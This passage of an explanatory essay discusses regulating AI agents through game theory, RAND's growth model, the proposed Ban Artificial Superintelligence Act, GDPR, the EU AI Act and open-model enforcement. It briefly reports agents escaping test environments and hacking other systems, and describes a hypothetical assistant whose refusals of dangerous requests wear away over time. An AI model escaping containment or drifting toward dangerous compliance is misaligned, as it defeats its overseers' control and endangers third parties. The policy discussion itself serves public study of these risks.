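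With a penalty of 3 for going further, A would instead do better by holding back, whatever B does. If B holds back, A would earn 5 by going further and 6 by holding back. If B goes further, A would earn 1 by going further and 2 by holding back.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If regulators catch only half of the companies that break the rule, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, and both companies go further again. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If B is in a country without the rule, A holds back and earns 2 while B earns 8. Opponents of American restrictions often make this argument about China, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

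The dilemma disappears if the companies would each earn 7 by going further, perhaps because overnight agents attract many new customers. A rule that holds them at 6 then costs each of them 1. Society might still want the rule despite this cost, because profits leave out harm to other people, such as the owner of a database that an agent deletes.

It is hard to tell which of the two situations the companies are in. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are at odds with President Trump because he has resisted calls for more government oversight. Companies in the first situation would want a rule that binds everyone but wouldn't hold back alone. But large companies might also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. For memory, the second situation seems more likely, since there is little sign that the companies lose anything when they all offer it.

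### RAND's estimate of what restraint would cost

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two extreme futures, neither meant as a forecast. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as the average person, and firms can create more of them by buying more computers.

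The two economies produce output *Y* as follows:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1 − α)

*K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology, and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of *ω* people. Capital's share of output, α, is about a third.

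Suppose an economy has 100 workers and adds 50 agents, each doing the work of two people. Its effective labour doubles from 100 to 200, so with the same capital and technology its output rises by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). Technology also improves faster in Agent World, because agents do research too.

Many of these inputs are very uncertain, so Sytsma ran simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 with values drawn from wide ranges. An agent could be worth between one and ten people, and society could spend between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware. The simulated price of computing fell by 15% a year until it reached 1% of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents could grow faster than the stock of computers.

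Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, though Sytsma also gives this figure as three times and nearly four times. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, in which agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

The average of 3.6 probably doesn't describe a typical simulation well. A steady growth lead of 3.8 percentage points for 20 years would make an economy only about twice as large (1.038^20 ≈ 2.1), and a lead of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. In some simulations Agent World's economy became several orders of magnitude larger, which would pull the average up.

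Much of the difference also comes from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, because human population growth limits Tool World in the model but not Agent World. The model assumes that developers have made agents safe and that the change causes no political backlash or costly disruption. It leaves out lost jobs, income distribution and environmental damage.

Sytsma estimates that the omitted benefits of restraint would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify choosing Tool World, depending on how much people dislike risk. That is less than it may sound. If a catastrophe would cost 50 years of GDP, lowering its probability by four percentage points would be worth two years of GDP.

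Few proposed rules would create anything like Tool World, which allows persistent memory and overnight jobs whose results a person approves. In the model, gains were largest when agents made up at least 90% of researchers and only marginal when agents were used for 10 to 50% of research. On these assumptions, requiring a person to approve a bookkeeping assistant's new instructions would reduce these gains very little, while banning AI that does AI research could reduce them a great deal.

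### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would impose that kind of ban. It has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

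The part that bears most on the four properties is a ban on "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from a libertarian magazine, explains that the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The list includes the capacity to:

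- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development,
- get around restrictions to hack into computers,
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,
- deceive humans, and
- modify its own functions.

The last three come from the account in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The phrase "modifying its own functions" could cover self-editing. An OpenClaw agent that writes a skill changes how it will do a task the next day, and a court might or might not count that as modifying its functions. A model whose weights change with use could also qualify. Persistent memory and long-running autonomy are not among these five traits, so an assistant that kept years of notes and worked every night might be legal.

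Reason objects that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. It quotes the sponsors' own press release, which describes current models that "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, and either one is enough to outlaw a model. The penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Reason seems to be right, judging by the quoted wording. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development work in August, which would be hard to call anything but automation. At the bill's launch, two months before Reason's article, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Those remarks address a different worry, because the pause depends on how much computing was used to train a system, while the ban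 on traits depends on what the system can do. Neither sponsor appears to have replied to Reason directly.

Some supporters of a ban would still defend listing traits. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a law against AI that causes extinction would come too late, and that regulators should ban concrete precursors with precise thresholds, as nuclear treaties did. "Modify its own functions" is too vague for that. A clearer rule would bar an agent from changing any file that its harness loads as instructions until a person approves the change. An inspector could test that in an afternoon. OpenClaw would fail with its default settings, which apply changes immediately.

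The bill has other critics. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) warned of lost medical advances and higher costs for families. Both wrote when the sponsors had announced the bill but not yet released its text.

Narrower bills may have a better chance of passing. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna planned a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). These bills would restrict using models such as Claude to build their successors, but they probably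 wouldn't restrict an invoice assistant that edits its checklist.

### Memory under European data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already affects memory in AI assistants, though it does not forbid it. The law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health data, and in many cases lets people have their data erased.

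Europeans have received AI memory features later or with fewer sources of information. In July 2026, Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers* found that basic memory worked in the EU in both ChatGPT and Gemini. But ChatGPT could not learn from a user's Gmail or library files there, and Google withheld the feature that lets Gemini look through a person's emails, documents and photos. A German user could have Gemini remember a nut allergy but couldn't ask it to find a hotel booking in their email.

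Data protection law is probably part of the explanation, though Notebookcheck doesn't give a reason. Google also withheld the feature in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU but have similar laws. However, its help pages list Australia, South Korea and Nigeria as excluded from some of this access, so European law can't be the whole explanation.

The GDPR may be a bigger obstacle to continual learning. When a user asks a company to erase a fact, the company can easily delete it from a memory file but not from a model's shared weights. The law therefore gives developers another reason to store what they learn about a person as text.

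### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". So it allows long-running autonomy and continual learning, but attaches conditions to them in "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. An assistant that only matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

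The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions the danger of trusting a machine too readily. But it does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no maximum running time. An agent could screen job applications all night if the employer had trained supervisors and a working stop button.

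If a high-risk system keeps learning, its developer has to reduce the risk that it learns from its own biased results. For example, a recruitment system that rejects older applicants might otherwise learn from those rejections. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change and had it assessed in advance.

That exception makes the rule workable for staged updates. A company could describe in advance what its system will learn and how much its behaviour may change. The rule is harder to apply to a system like CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that gradually stops refusing dangerous requests, because its developer never planned that change and might not notice when the change became substantial.

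These duties were set to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so companies may not have to meet them yet.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, which might be more than it gains from one risky feature.

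The first large test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) described how the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

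Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute could depend on whether a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the real internet counts as real-world testing. Even if the Commission wins, the likely result is better containment and reporting, because the investigations concern how the companies control their agents in tests. Customers could still have agents that work overnight.

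### Statements on human control

Governments made several promises about human control in late 2026, and most of them say nothing specific about how agents may work.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Both phrases are too vague to settle whether an agent must ask before every payment or may pay unsupervised as long as its owner could, in theory, switch it off.

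US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. This would rule out level L5 autonomy, in which the user only observes, for those decisions. But "involved" could mean little more than clicking "approve", and no written statement from the talks included the requirement.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed a more formal process. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta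 did not sign. It adds no penalty for the two companies and leaves some of their main rivals free to go further.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants more countries to join a "Manchester Compact". His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. An agreement on oversight could eventually specify which actions need a person's approval, but the proposal doesn't yet.

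Burnham may find the G20 reluctant. Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulators specifically for AI. A compact could instead work through existing regulators, with bank supervisors setting rules for payments and medical regulators setting rules for treatment. The campaign group ControlAI wants something stricter and is working with legislators in several countries on bans on superintelligent AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

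### What could be enforced against open models

A few companies sell most of the popular assistants, so regulators could enforce many rules about them fairly easily. An inspector can open an account and check whether memory is on by default, whether new skills need approval, and whether the agent can make payments on its own. Hosted services also keep logs, which regulators could demand after an incident.

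None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download and run in their own harness. Someone who does this on a private computer is unlikely to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in a thousand and an illegal agent saves its owner £2,000, the fine would have to exceed £2 million to deter a purely self-interested owner.

Limits on training don't solve this, because a model doesn't have to be especially large to run overnight. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (weight) the model uses and each token it reads. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

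6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion = 5.4 × 10^24 operations

That is just over half the threshold for the pause in the American bill. With a good harness, such a model could still keep notes, edit its instructions and work overnight.

The bill would also ban possession of systems with precursor traits, so a person could break the law merely by downloading one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which predates the full text, also counted a system as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. That wording allows for harnesses, but regulators would have to guess what other people could build around a model. An American law would also do nothing about copies abroad without the international agreements that the bill calls for.

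Regulators could instead control the places where agents act. A bank could require a person's approval for every payment above £500, whichever model drafted it. Cloud companies could refuse to host agents that lack a stop button. Such rules would not cover an agent that only reads files on its owner's computer, but they would cover many actions that could hurt somebody else.

A law could keep a property optional for ordinary firms even if some hobbyists broke it. If the large sellers all had to follow the same rule, none of them would lose many customers to the others by obeying it, and most businesses wouldn't want an illegal agent handling their accounts. That could work for unapproved payments or skills, but not for a system so dangerous that one copy could cause a catastrophe, because the law would then have to stop every hobbyist too.
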